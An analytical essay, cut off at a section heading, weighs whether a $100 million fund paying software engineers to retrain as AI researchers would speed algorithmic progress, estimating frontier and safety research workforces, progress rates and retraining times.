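# Paying software engineers to move into AI research, and whether it would speed up algorithmic progress

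## The proposal and what must be true for it to work

AI models improve when companies train them with more computing power and when researchers find methods that use that power more efficiently. Few people can find such methods. Software engineers are far more numerous and already have some of the skills, so a philanthropist or a government might pay them to retrain as AI researchers, hoping to speed up the search for better methods.

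A $100 million fund could pay 1,000 software engineers $100,000 each for one year. Each payment would be a conditional grant, meaning that engineers receive it only in return for leaving their jobs, retraining, and then doing AI research. It would also serve as a stipend, the regular living support that trainees and researchers draw, usually below a market salary. These grants would use up the whole fund, so either someone else would have to supply teachers, supervisors and computing power for experiments, or the fund would have to support fewer people. If retraining takes four months, the fund buys at most 667 person-years of research, and most of any benefit would have to come from people who stay in the field after the money stops.

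Related programmes already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a fellowship that gives funding and mentorship to promising technical people regardless of previous experience.

### The work the engineers would move into

An AI project runs from an idea through small experiments to a trained model. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents one such project, SmolLM3, in unusual detail. SmolLM3 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One design choice concerned attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. The standard version needs a lot of memory, about 4 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens (word pieces) in one common 8-billion-parameter model. A variant called grouped-query attention needs less.

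In a laboratory that divides the work, a research scientist (whose main job is to choose research questions and design experiments) would propose that the variant saves memory without hurting quality, and would decide what result would settle the question. A research engineer, whose main job is to build, run and debug the experiments and training systems, would write the variant into the code, adjust the rest of the model so that both versions have about the same number of parameters, and train each one. Hugging Face's usual test model had 1 billion parameters and took a day and a half to train on eight H100 AI chips. A software engineer in the same organisation might never work on the model. *MLE vs SWE vs Research Scientist* (Bessi, 2026) gives an insider's account of that job, which covers data pipelines, the systems that serve finished models, and the tools other people use to run experiments.

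If the variant passes, it becomes part of the design, and the next test builds on that design. Hugging Face ran over 100 such tests, which researchers call ablations. The main training run then used 384 chips for 30 days, apart from a restart after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

In practice, the jobs of research scientist and research engineer overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) reviewed job descriptions at the large AI companies and found research scientists who mostly write software and engineers who are first authors of papers. Employers typically want a doctorate and publications from a research scientist, while strong coding and systems experience can be enough for a research engineer, so research engineering is the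 realistic target for most of the fund's 1,000 people. According to Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no earlier machine-learning experience. This is encouraging evidence that people can move into the field, but these people passed Anthropic's interviews, and a fund that has to fill 1,000 places may not be able to choose as strictly.

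### Algorithmic progress and its speed

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute (the computing power spent on training) needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Suppose training a model takes 9,000 chips for three months this year. If training an equally capable model takes 3,000 chips for three months next year, and 1,000 the year after, algorithmic progress is 3x a year. A company can instead use all 9,000 chips and get a better model.

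The gains from individual discoveries multiply. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Six improvements of 1.2x multiply to almost 3x, so a year of progress can consist of a handful of modest discoveries. This gives a rough sense of how much extra researchers would have to add.

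Published estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress range from 3x to 60x, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI. The usual figure for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is 3x. Estimates for the whole stack, which adds the later stages that teach a model to reason and to act as an assistant, go up to about 10x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists both figures and a whole-stack estimate of 3.5x. The 10x figure is a personal best guess that Anson Ho published in February 2026 in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Ho's 80% interval is 2x to 50x.

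Some of the disagreement comes from what the estimates cover. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, does not depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's own data as showing little pretraining difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If that reading is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages, and an estimate based on pretraining loss would miss it.

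Sparse data widens the range of estimates further. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so researchers fit trend lines to a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against extrapolating from this comparison, because a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5 to the power 12, or 244 million-fold, in a year. The highest serious estimates are of something slightly different, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Aaron Scher calls this catch-up progress in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Latecomers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which reduces the compute they need but doesn't advance the best models.

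The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with its predecessor. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x in very small training runs and 26x in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolating to larger runs, they attribute most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit grows with compute. If they are right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from growing compute budgets. However, their extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, which is a long way to extend the results of one set of small experiments.

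Much of the progress also comes from better data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public recipe and each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12.0x gain and better models 3.7x. Collecting, filtering and testing data is closer to what software engineers already do, so this slightly strengthens the case for the fund. However, Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, and they credit model research mainly with making very large training runs possible.

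Finally, the older figures may be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

A funder can remove part of this uncertainty by measuring the benefit in time. A programme that makes progress 1% faster for a year leaves the field 3.65 days ahead of where it would have been, whether the rate of progress is 3x or 10x a year. Measured in compute, the same programme raises the year's progress from 3x to 3.03x, or from 10x to 10.23x.

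### Five links from the money to the progress

The proposal works only if all of the following hold:

1. The existing workforce is small enough for 1,000 more people to matter.
2. Enough software engineers could do the work.
3. The money moves people who would not have moved anyway.
4. Those people produce useful research.
5. Research labour limits progress.

Losses at each step compound. If half of the 1,000 grantees can do the work, and half of those would have moved without a grant, the grants add only 250 capable researchers, before any losses at later steps.

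The relevant workforce is people in frontier AI research, meaning research and research engineering that improves the most capable general-purpose models, as distinct from selling or deploying them. A thousand more people would enlarge a workforce of 10,000 by a tenth and one of 100,000 by a hundredth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. If a workforce of 10,000 doubled in a year, ordinary hiring would add the first 1,000 people in about seven weeks, as many as the fund would add if it succeeded with every grantee.

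Ability is hard to judge because coding is only part of the job. Hugging Face puts much weight on knowing which experiments are worth running, a skill that researchers call research taste. Engineers who lack it will leave training to run careful experiments on questions that don't matter, and will take up their senior supervisors' time. AI agents may make this problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues describe a future in which agents can do only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste, and human labour limits progress. In that future, a retrained engineer whose main strength is writing code would add to work that agents can already do.

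Additionality is the share of an outcome that would not have happened without the payment, in this case the share of engineers who moved into AI research because of the money. If 700 of the 1,000 engineers would have gone into AI research that year anyway, additionality is 30%, and each extra researcher has cost $333,000 instead of $100,000. This failure is easy to miss because the fund's own records would still show all 1,000 people doing research at the end of the year.

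Even if the right people move, most of them may contribute very little. Josephson's team tested known techniques on a model of 165 million parameters, and three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, so cheap experiments can confirm real improvements. But Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to techniques that help only with large amounts of compute, nearly all of them the Transformer and its derivatives. Because the gains are so uneven, the programme's value depends on a few grantees whom nobody can identify in advance. If no such grantee emerges, the fund will have paid for papers whose improvements disappear when a company tries them on a large model.

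The claim that research labour limits progress is the most contested of the five. The main rival view is that the limit is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train or serve the released model. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. One of Hugging Face's standard ablations takes 288 chip-hours. If each of the fund's 1,000 grantees ran one a week, they would use 288,000 chip-hours a week, more than SmolLM3's entire main training run. The fund has no money for chips, so if compute is the limit, capable people would be left waiting for machines.

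However, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that additional research labour from AI systems has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a compute limit. That would rule out the strongest versions of the compute objection, though Davidson still thinks compute could limit progress later. The result applies only partly to the fund, because those AI systems worked inside a company with a very large supply of chips. Adding people also makes research harder to organise. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

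### What the funder wants

A funder could have any of three aims, and the same result can be a success under one and a failure under another.

The broadest aim is faster AI progress overall. The measure of success is then how much sooner frontier advances arrive, regardless of where the grantees live or who employs them.

A funder who wants more safety research, meaning work on keeping AI systems controllable and making them do what people intend, would measure success by the number of additional safety researchers. Someone who leaves a team that improves models to join one that studies their failures is a full success by that measure, even though the AI workforce has not grown. Faster algorithmic progress may even be a drawback. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through an example with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, in which a model that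 needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips therefore has to cover smaller and smaller ones, and *The Closing Window* concludes that this would probably become infeasible at some point.

A government may mainly want more AI researchers in its own country. In that case it gains when a foreign researcher immigrates, even though the number of researchers worldwide stays the same, and it loses when a grantee emigrates.

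Whether a grant succeeds depends on what its funder wanted. An engineer in Leeds might take the grant, learn quickly, and join a company in San Francisco to work on pretraining. If the engineer would not have made the move otherwise, a funder that wanted faster progress has got what it paid for. The same outcome would mean that a British government had trained someone for another country's industry, or that a safety funder had paid to speed up the development of systems it was worried about.

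## Counting the people who do frontier AI research

About 10,000 people do frontier AI research, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 5,000 to 16,000. The range is wide because their employers seldom publish how many of their staff do research. Estimating the number therefore means starting from total headcounts, which are fairly well known for two companies, and working out what share of the staff to include.

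The answer also depends on who counts as a frontier AI researcher. The widest definition below covers about a thousand times as many people as the narrower ones.

| Circle | Who is in it | Late 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named contributors | People whom the laboratories list as authors of their reports on new models | 5,000–8,000 names | Some lists include people who helped only briefly |
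| Research staff | Research scientists and research engineers at the leading laboratories | 5,000–16,000 | The research share is a guess |
| All technical staff | The above, plus engineers who work on products, infrastructure and security | 14,000–23,000 | Only Anthropic's technical share is known |
| AI skills on LinkedIn | Anyone who lists AI skills or holds an AI job | 5–10 million | People describe themselves |

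The laboratories in the first three rows are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI, and China's six leading AI firms. The Chinese firms are slightly behind the American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best model that anyone can download, made by the Chinese firm Z.ai, performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The count leaves out universities and smaller companies, so it is somewhat too low for a funder who thinks important methods often come from them.

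### Total staff at the laboratories

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable, because the company had to disclose it to investors. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. Headcount grew 5.6x in 21 months, or 2.7x a year.

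*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average cost of an employee at $106,920 a month, or $320,760 a quarter. Dividing $1.7 billion by $320,760 gives 5,300, which matches the headcount in the filing so exactly that Kabir almost certainly calculated the average by dividing the pay bill by that headcount. The average is therefore probably not independent confirmation of the headcount.

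Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated on 18 May 2026, gives a lower figure of around 3,000 employees. This is compatible with the filing, allowing for the different dates. If Anthropic grew at a steady 2.7x a year, it had 3,000 employees in early March and nearly 3,700 by mid-May. Either the figure was a couple of months old when the chart was updated, or hiring sped up over the summer.

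OpenAI has published nothing as precise. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports roughly 4,500 employees and a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require hiring about 12 people a day. At that pace, 3,500 hires take 292 days, so the figure of 4,500 dates from about the middle of March. If OpenAI has kept to its plan, it had about 6,900 employees on 30 September. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, so it grew by about 2.2x a year up to March 2026. Another six and a half months at that rate also gives 6,900. OpenAI may have fallen behind its hiring target, so 6,000 is a reasonable low estimate.

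Google DeepMind is harder to count, partly because it is a division of a much larger company. Epoch AI points out in the notes to its database of AI companies that many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. Some Google employees outside the division also work on AI. The best public estimates for September 2025, many of them from market-research firms that collect LinkedIn profiles and survey companies, put Google DeepMind at 6,700 people, growing 1.4x a year. At that rate, it would have about 9,400 by September 2026.

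Those estimates probably run high. The same set put OpenAI at 7,400 people in September 2025, 1.6 times the number it seems to have had six months later. It put Anthropic at 2,300. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, the company tripled in size in the year to October 2026, so it must have had about 1,800 people at the time. The estimate was 1.3 times that number. Dividing Google DeepMind's 9,400 by 1.3 gives 7,200, and dividing it by the unrounded OpenAI ratio gives 5,700. The calculation at the end of this section uses both of these figures and the original 9,400.

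Much less is known about Meta and xAI. In September 2025, the estimates for Meta's AI division and xAI were both below Anthropic's 2,300. Together they might now have 2,000 to 5,000 people, but this is little better than a guess. Headcount is also a poor measure of research capacity at xAI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 openings there for people who produce and label training data, work that the other American laboratories mostly give to contractors.

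Contractors complicate other headcounts too. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epoch AI's database separates figures for a whole company, an AI division, a single role and contractors, and gives each figure a confidence rating. A funder who collects headcounts from news reports should do the same, since they could otherwise easily compare a figure that includes several hundred data labellers with one that leaves them out.

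### How fast the workforce grows

Total staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-documented companies, has grown by 2x to 3x a year for several years. According to Pasricha's figures, Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic roughly tripled again in 2024. Google DeepMind, which was already large, has grown more slowly.

Research staff have probably grown more slowly than total staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring many people to sell their products. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. About half of the increase at Anthropic, and more than half at OpenAI, came from technical roles helping customers use AI. A careless count of researchers would include the engineers in these roles, because they have AI skills and work at a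 frontier laboratory, but they don't improve the models.

### The research share

The share of Anthropic's employees on technical teams is an upper limit on the share who do research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), another Chinese report on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, states that the technical share fell from 61% to 56%. Anthropic attributes the fall to the ordinary growth of business functions and to coding tools that let non-technical employees build their own software. At 56%, about 3,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be technical, and the same share at OpenAI would be about 3,900.

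That 3,000 includes product engineers, security engineers and the people who keep Claude running for customers, and job titles don't separate them from researchers. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* describes 1,680 résumés of Anthropic engineers, about 80% of whom had the title "Member of Technical Staff". Only 13.7%, or 230 people, had a doctorate. Counting doctorates would therefore miss most research engineers and include some people who do other work. The source is second-hand, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

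According to the study, junior employees fell from 21% of Anthropic's technical staff to 14%, leaving only about 400. The fund wants to bring in 1,000 newcomers at once, more than twice the number of junior technical employees at Anthropic, one of the largest laboratories.

#### Why vacancies are a poor guide

Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Multiplying these shares by the companies' headcounts almost certainly underestimates the number of researchers, giving about 640 at Anthropic and 480 at OpenAI.

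Vacancies show whom a company wants to add, not what its existing staff do. A company that already has a large research group and is building a sales force from almost nothing will advertise mostly for salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson also note that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. By their figures, OpenAI had 21 openings for its chip project, about 3% of its listings, so it had roughly 700 listings in all and about 50 in research. Yet it planned to hire 3,500 people by the end of the year, or five for every listing. Laboratories also approach well-known researchers directly, and those jobs may never appear on a careers page. The advertisements also don't clearly separate research from engineering. For example, Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning, work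 that improves frontier models whichever heading the vacancies come under.

Vacancy shares are more useful as a rough guide to how the mix of staff is changing. Suppose a third of Anthropic's 3,000 employees in March were researchers, and so were 12% of the next 2,300 people it hired. By September it would have had 1,000 + 276 = 1,276 researchers, or 24% of the company. The company would have grown by 77%, but its research staff would have grown by only 28%, or about 1.5x a year.

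The September share depends on the assumed starting share. If a fifth of the staff were researchers in March, the September share would be 17%. If half were, which would mean that nearly all technical staff did research, it would be 34%. For OpenAI, with 4,500 employees in March, 6,900 in September and 7% of new hires in research, the same three starting shares give 15%, 24% and 35%. So 25% is a sensible middle estimate for both companies, with a low of 15% and a high of 35%. This calculation assumes that the companies hired in the same proportions as they advertised. If they recruited many researchers privately, the true shares are higher.

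If a research workforce of 10,000 grew 1.5x a year, ordinary hiring would add 1,000 people in about twelve weeks, rather than seven if it doubled every year. The fund would still bring forward hiring that the companies do by themselves every few months.

#### Author lists as a check

Some laboratories name everyone who worked on a model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits about 280 people, three-quarters of the company's roughly 375 employees at the time, although the list includes people who worked on deployment, policy and legal matters. OpenAI has since grown more than tenfold and now sells to a very large number of customers, so a similar share is unlikely today. But the list shows that the company started out as mostly a research organisation, which makes a present share of only 7% hard to believe.

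DeepSeek's late-2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists more than 500. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000, which would be over half of Google DeepMind's staff at the time if they all worked there. Many of them probably didn't, and someone who spent two weeks evaluating one feature gets the same credit as someone who spent the year on pretraining. If the average contributor spent half their time on the model, 3,000 people would amount to 1,500 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time.

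Google's list suggests that the research share is higher at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic. This is expected, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. A range of 25% to 50% seems reasonable, with a central estimate of 40%.

If the other ten laboratories each had between 200 and 500 contributors to their latest models, the innermost circle would hold 5,000 to 8,000 names. Google credits people so generously that this circle doesn't fit entirely inside the circle of research staff. Author lists are best used for one company at a time, to check whether an estimate from headcounts is roughly right.

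#### What a headcount leaves out

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the AI agents that Anthropic employees directly supervise were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They describe human attention as the bottleneck, because someone has to read what the agents produce.

Counting people still makes sense for the fund, since it wants to know how much 1,000 more people would enlarge the group. But the comparison is fair only if each newcomer has as many agents as a current researcher, and someone other than the fund would have to pay for those agents.

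### Everyone with AI skills

Most claims that the world has millions of AI specialists are based on the outermost circle. LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they list AI skills on their profile or hold an AI job. The OECD republishes this data through its AI observatory as shares of each country's members, and the highest share in 2024 was about 2%, in Israel. If between 0.5% and 1% of LinkedIn's more than one billion members qualify, the circle contains 5 to 10 million people.

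The LinkedIn count is nearly useless for estimating how many people do frontier AI research. It includes analysts who have taken a course and developers who build applications on someone else's model. People add skills to their profiles when those skills are in fashion, so the count can rise quickly even if nobody has learned anything new. It also misses most researchers in China, where LinkedIn closed its service in 2023. LinkedIn data is better suited to comparing countries where people use the site in similar ways, which may interest a government that wants to know whether it is gaining or losing AI specialists.

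A fund that used this group as its denominator would conclude that 1,000 more people would enlarge the workforce by 0.02% or less, and would probably drop the idea of paying engineers to move.

### The AI safety workforce

For a funder who wants more safety research, the relevant workforce is much smaller. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, is about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety research, up from about 300 in 2022. About 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

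The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. The list has 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, of which 620 were at organisations still active in 2025. A curve fitted to the data shows growth of 21% a year. If that growth continued, the field had about 750 FTEs by late 2026.

The method leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that don't present themselves as safety organisations. This is a large gap in universities, where a researcher may divide their time between safety and other topics. The list also includes few Chinese groups, and its numbers for the organisations it does include are rough. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there thought 18 was closer. The counts of 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind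 and 15 at OpenAI also look low, since the three companies together employed several thousand technical people.

Other errors make the count too high. Not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research, and Apart Research appears in the list twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The omissions are probably larger than these errors, and a true figure of 1,000 or even 1,500 would not be surprising.

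Even so, a thousand additional people would enlarge frontier research by about a tenth, but would more than double a safety field of 750 or enlarge one of 1,500 by two-thirds. The same $100 million could therefore change the composition of the safety field far more than that of AI research as a whole. It would also strain the safety field more, because the newcomers would need supervision from existing researchers, whom they may outnumber.

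Some people belong to both groups. Anthropic's safety researchers are on its payroll, and some of their work makes models more useful, so adding the two counts would count these researchers twice.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table multiplies each headcount for 30 September 2026 by an assumed research share. For the Chinese firms, it instead uses an assumed number of researchers per firm, with DeepSeek's list of about 200 names as the low figure. The middle and high figures are two and four times that because some of the other Chinese firms belong to much larger companies.

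| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 11,300 × 15% = 1,695 | 12,200 × 25% = 3,050 | 12,200 × 35% = 4,270 |
| Google DeepMind | 5,700 × 25% = 1,425 | 7,200 × 40% = 2,880 | 9,400 × 50% = 4,700 |
| Meta and xAI | 2,000 × 25% = 500 | 3,500 × 40% = 1,400 | 5,000 × 50% = 2,500 |
| Six Chinese firms | 6 × 200 = 1,200 | 6 × 400 = 2,400 | 6 × 800 = 4,800 |
| **Total** | **4,820** | **9,730** | **16,270** |

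The same headcounts give estimates of roughly 14,000, 18,000 and 23,000 for the wider group of all technical staff. These count 56% of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, an assumed 80% at the other American laboratories, and the Chinese researchers without adjustment.

Better information about research shares would improve the estimate more than better headcounts. If OpenAI had 1,000 more employees than assumed, the middle estimate would rise by 250. If the research share at OpenAI and Anthropic were 35% instead of 25%, the middle estimate would rise by 1,220. A funder with contacts at the laboratories could learn a lot by asking how many people have access to the clusters researchers use for experiments.

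The low and high columns would be right only if all the errors went in the same direction, which is unlikely, so the true number is probably closer to the middle. In round numbers, the estimates are 5,000, 10,000 and 16,000 frontier researchers. If all 1,000 of the fund's engineers joined them, the workforce would grow by 20%, 10% or 6%.

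## Estimating how many software engineers could switch

The world has more than 20 million professional software developers. Perhaps 6,000 of them could learn frontier research engineering in about six months and would leave their jobs for a $100,000 grant. The number could be anywhere from 700 to 29,000, because nobody has measured how many developers could learn the work or how many would accept the grant.

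### The number of developers

Counts of the world's developers differ by more than a factor of two. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* gives the highest, 48.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, including amateurs. SlashData, a market-research firm, combines its own surveys of more than 10,000 developers with employment statistics and activity on programming websites. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports that 36.5 million of the 47 million developers SlashData counted in early 2025 were professionals. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives a total of 27 million, and JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground* gives 20.8 million professionals for 2025.

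SlashData and JetBrains presumably define "professional" differently. The JetBrains figure is the safer starting point for the fund, since a narrow definition is more likely to exclude people who write code only occasionally.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,717,800 US software developer jobs in 2025, with median pay of $135,980.

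### The job market in 2026

American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak, according to *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that jobs for developers and testers will grow by 10% over ten years, down from the 15% it projected a year ago.

Job advertisements look healthier. The job site Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, found that advertisements for US software developers rose almost 15% between February 2025 and June 2026, although they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the past year's increase. But advertisements are weaker evidence than hires because generative AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*.

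Young engineers have the most difficulty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and sorted occupations by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar fall of 20% for young software developers alone.

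Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 once they account for education. For the fund, the cause matters less than how employment fell. Employers hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them, and base pay hasn't adjusted, so engineers who have jobs are mostly keeping them at the same salaries.

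A weak job market makes the grant more attractive to unemployed engineers. An engineer with a steady job at the US median salary gives up about $36,000 by taking a $100,000 grant for a year. An unemployed engineer who would need six months to find the same job would earn $68,000 that year, so the grant leaves them $32,000 better off.

A weak market can also make engineers with secure jobs less willing to switch, because they would take longer to find another engineering job if the move into research failed. Six months of searching would cost another $68,000, nearly tripling the cost of a failed attempt. A weak market therefore mostly helps the fund recruit new graduates and the unemployed, many of whom have little of the experience that research engineering needs. Engineers who already have AI skills are harder to attract. Fortune (2026) quotes Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, saying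 that AI software developers now earn a wage premium.

### What engineers know and what they have to learn

Engineers who have run large systems already know much of what a training run requires. Training on hundreds of chips is a distributed-systems problem, in which many machines must work together on one job and keep going when some fail. Experience in speeding up code is also useful, because it lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A 2024 Anthropic advertisement for a research engineer said strong candidates might know high-performance computing and Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. It did not require experience with language models or machine-learning research.

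Software engineers' debugging skills only partly carry over to AI research. Ordinary software usually fails visibly, by crashing or giving a wrong answer, but training code with a mistake in it may run normally and produce a slightly worse model. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and former engineer at the payments company Stripe, ran into this problem when he first tried machine learning in 2017. *How I became a machine learning practitioner* describes small bugs that had been corrupting his results the whole time. He was sometimes unsure which version of the code an experiment had used, or found that he had not properly saved an earlier result he needed for comparison. A colleague soon got better results without Brockman's code, and Brockman gave up machine learning on that project.

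Better experiment design would have prevented some of this. A useful experiment has a baseline, changes one thing at a time, and is recorded well enough for someone else to repeat it. Engineers also need enough statistics to tell an improvement from luck. Suppose a new way of filtering data raises a model's test score by 0.3 points. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.5 points, comparing one run with the filter to one without it gives almost no evidence that the filter helps.

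Training dynamics, or how a model changes during training, will be new to most engineers. For example, the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Setting it too high makes training unstable, and setting it too low wastes compute. Researchers usually vary it during a run, and choosing a good schedule takes practice. After nine months, Brockman still counted this among the skills he needed to work on.

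Research taste probably takes longest to acquire, because people learn it from the results of their own experiments, which come slowly. Christina Kim, a software engineer who became a research engineer at OpenAI, says in the company's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024) that research is even harder to schedule than engineering. She also says researchers have to learn when to keep working on an idea and when to drop it.

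Engineers who are used to shipping a rough version and improving it may be less likely than academics to spend too long perfecting an idea before they have any result. At the same event, the mathematician Brydon Eastman said that only about half of his cohort in OpenAI's residency, a six-month training programme, received job offers. Those who missed out, especially some of the academics, tended to make this mistake.

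### How long the switch took

Tom Brown had spent eight years building web startups when he decided in 2015 to move into AI. In *How I made the switch to AI research*, he recounts setting aside three months to see whether he could make progress, working through courses with a reading group, and getting a position at OpenAI after six months of focused work. He later became first author of the GPT-3 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic. Kim studied on her own, then spent six months in OpenAI's Scholars programme, which gave people without a research background a project and a group to learn with. She went on to work on ChatGPT and GPT-4.

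Brockman's second attempt, in November 2018, went better than his first. He spent three months building and training small language models, reading papers line by line, and rewriting part of an existing model to make it faster. He then started a real project, and nine months after he began he felt competent but not yet expert. He concluded from OpenAI's training programmes that engineers who know linear algebra and probability well need only a few months of self-study to become machine-learning engineers.

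Based on these accounts, six months is a reasonable estimate for retraining, though Brockman started useful work sooner. If retraining takes six months instead of four, the fund's 1,000 one-year grants would pay for at most 500 person-years of research, down from 667.

Six months may still be too optimistic for an average grantee. People who study for half a year and make no progress rarely write about it, and these three had unusually good help. Two of OpenAI's leading researchers advised Brockman on his project, and Kim lived with OpenAI researchers. The fund could not provide similar help to 1,000 people.

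### What laboratories say about experience

The half of Anthropic's technical staff who arrived without machine-learning experience were not necessarily software engineers. They could be mostly physicists and mathematicians, or mostly programmers who never went to graduate school. The company's recruitment page also says that about half of the technical staff have doctorates, a far larger share than in BestHub's sample, perhaps partly because the sample leaves out some research staff. If doctorates were unrelated to machine-learning experience, a quarter of the technical staff would have arrived with neither. The staff who arrived with neither are the best evidence that ordinary software engineers can make the switch, and their share could be anywhere from almost zero to a half.

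Requirements also differ between jobs. Anthropic's *Join the team*, an older version of the recruitment page, says that some roles do need machine-learning experience. In one advertisement, for an engineer to work on how models split text into tokens, Anthropic asks for "demonstrated machine learning expertise".

OpenAI recruits outsiders through its residency, which looks for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience instead of people already working at other AI laboratories (Fortune, 2025). In its 2026 advertisement, OpenAI also welcomes self-taught engineers. When OpenAI launched the residency, its earlier mentorship programmes had produced only a little over 20 full-time hires in three years. Those hires made up one in six of its technical staff at the time, so outsiders can become valuable researchers. However, the fund wants about fifty times as many people in a single year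 as those programmes produced in three.

### A search for people who already have the skills

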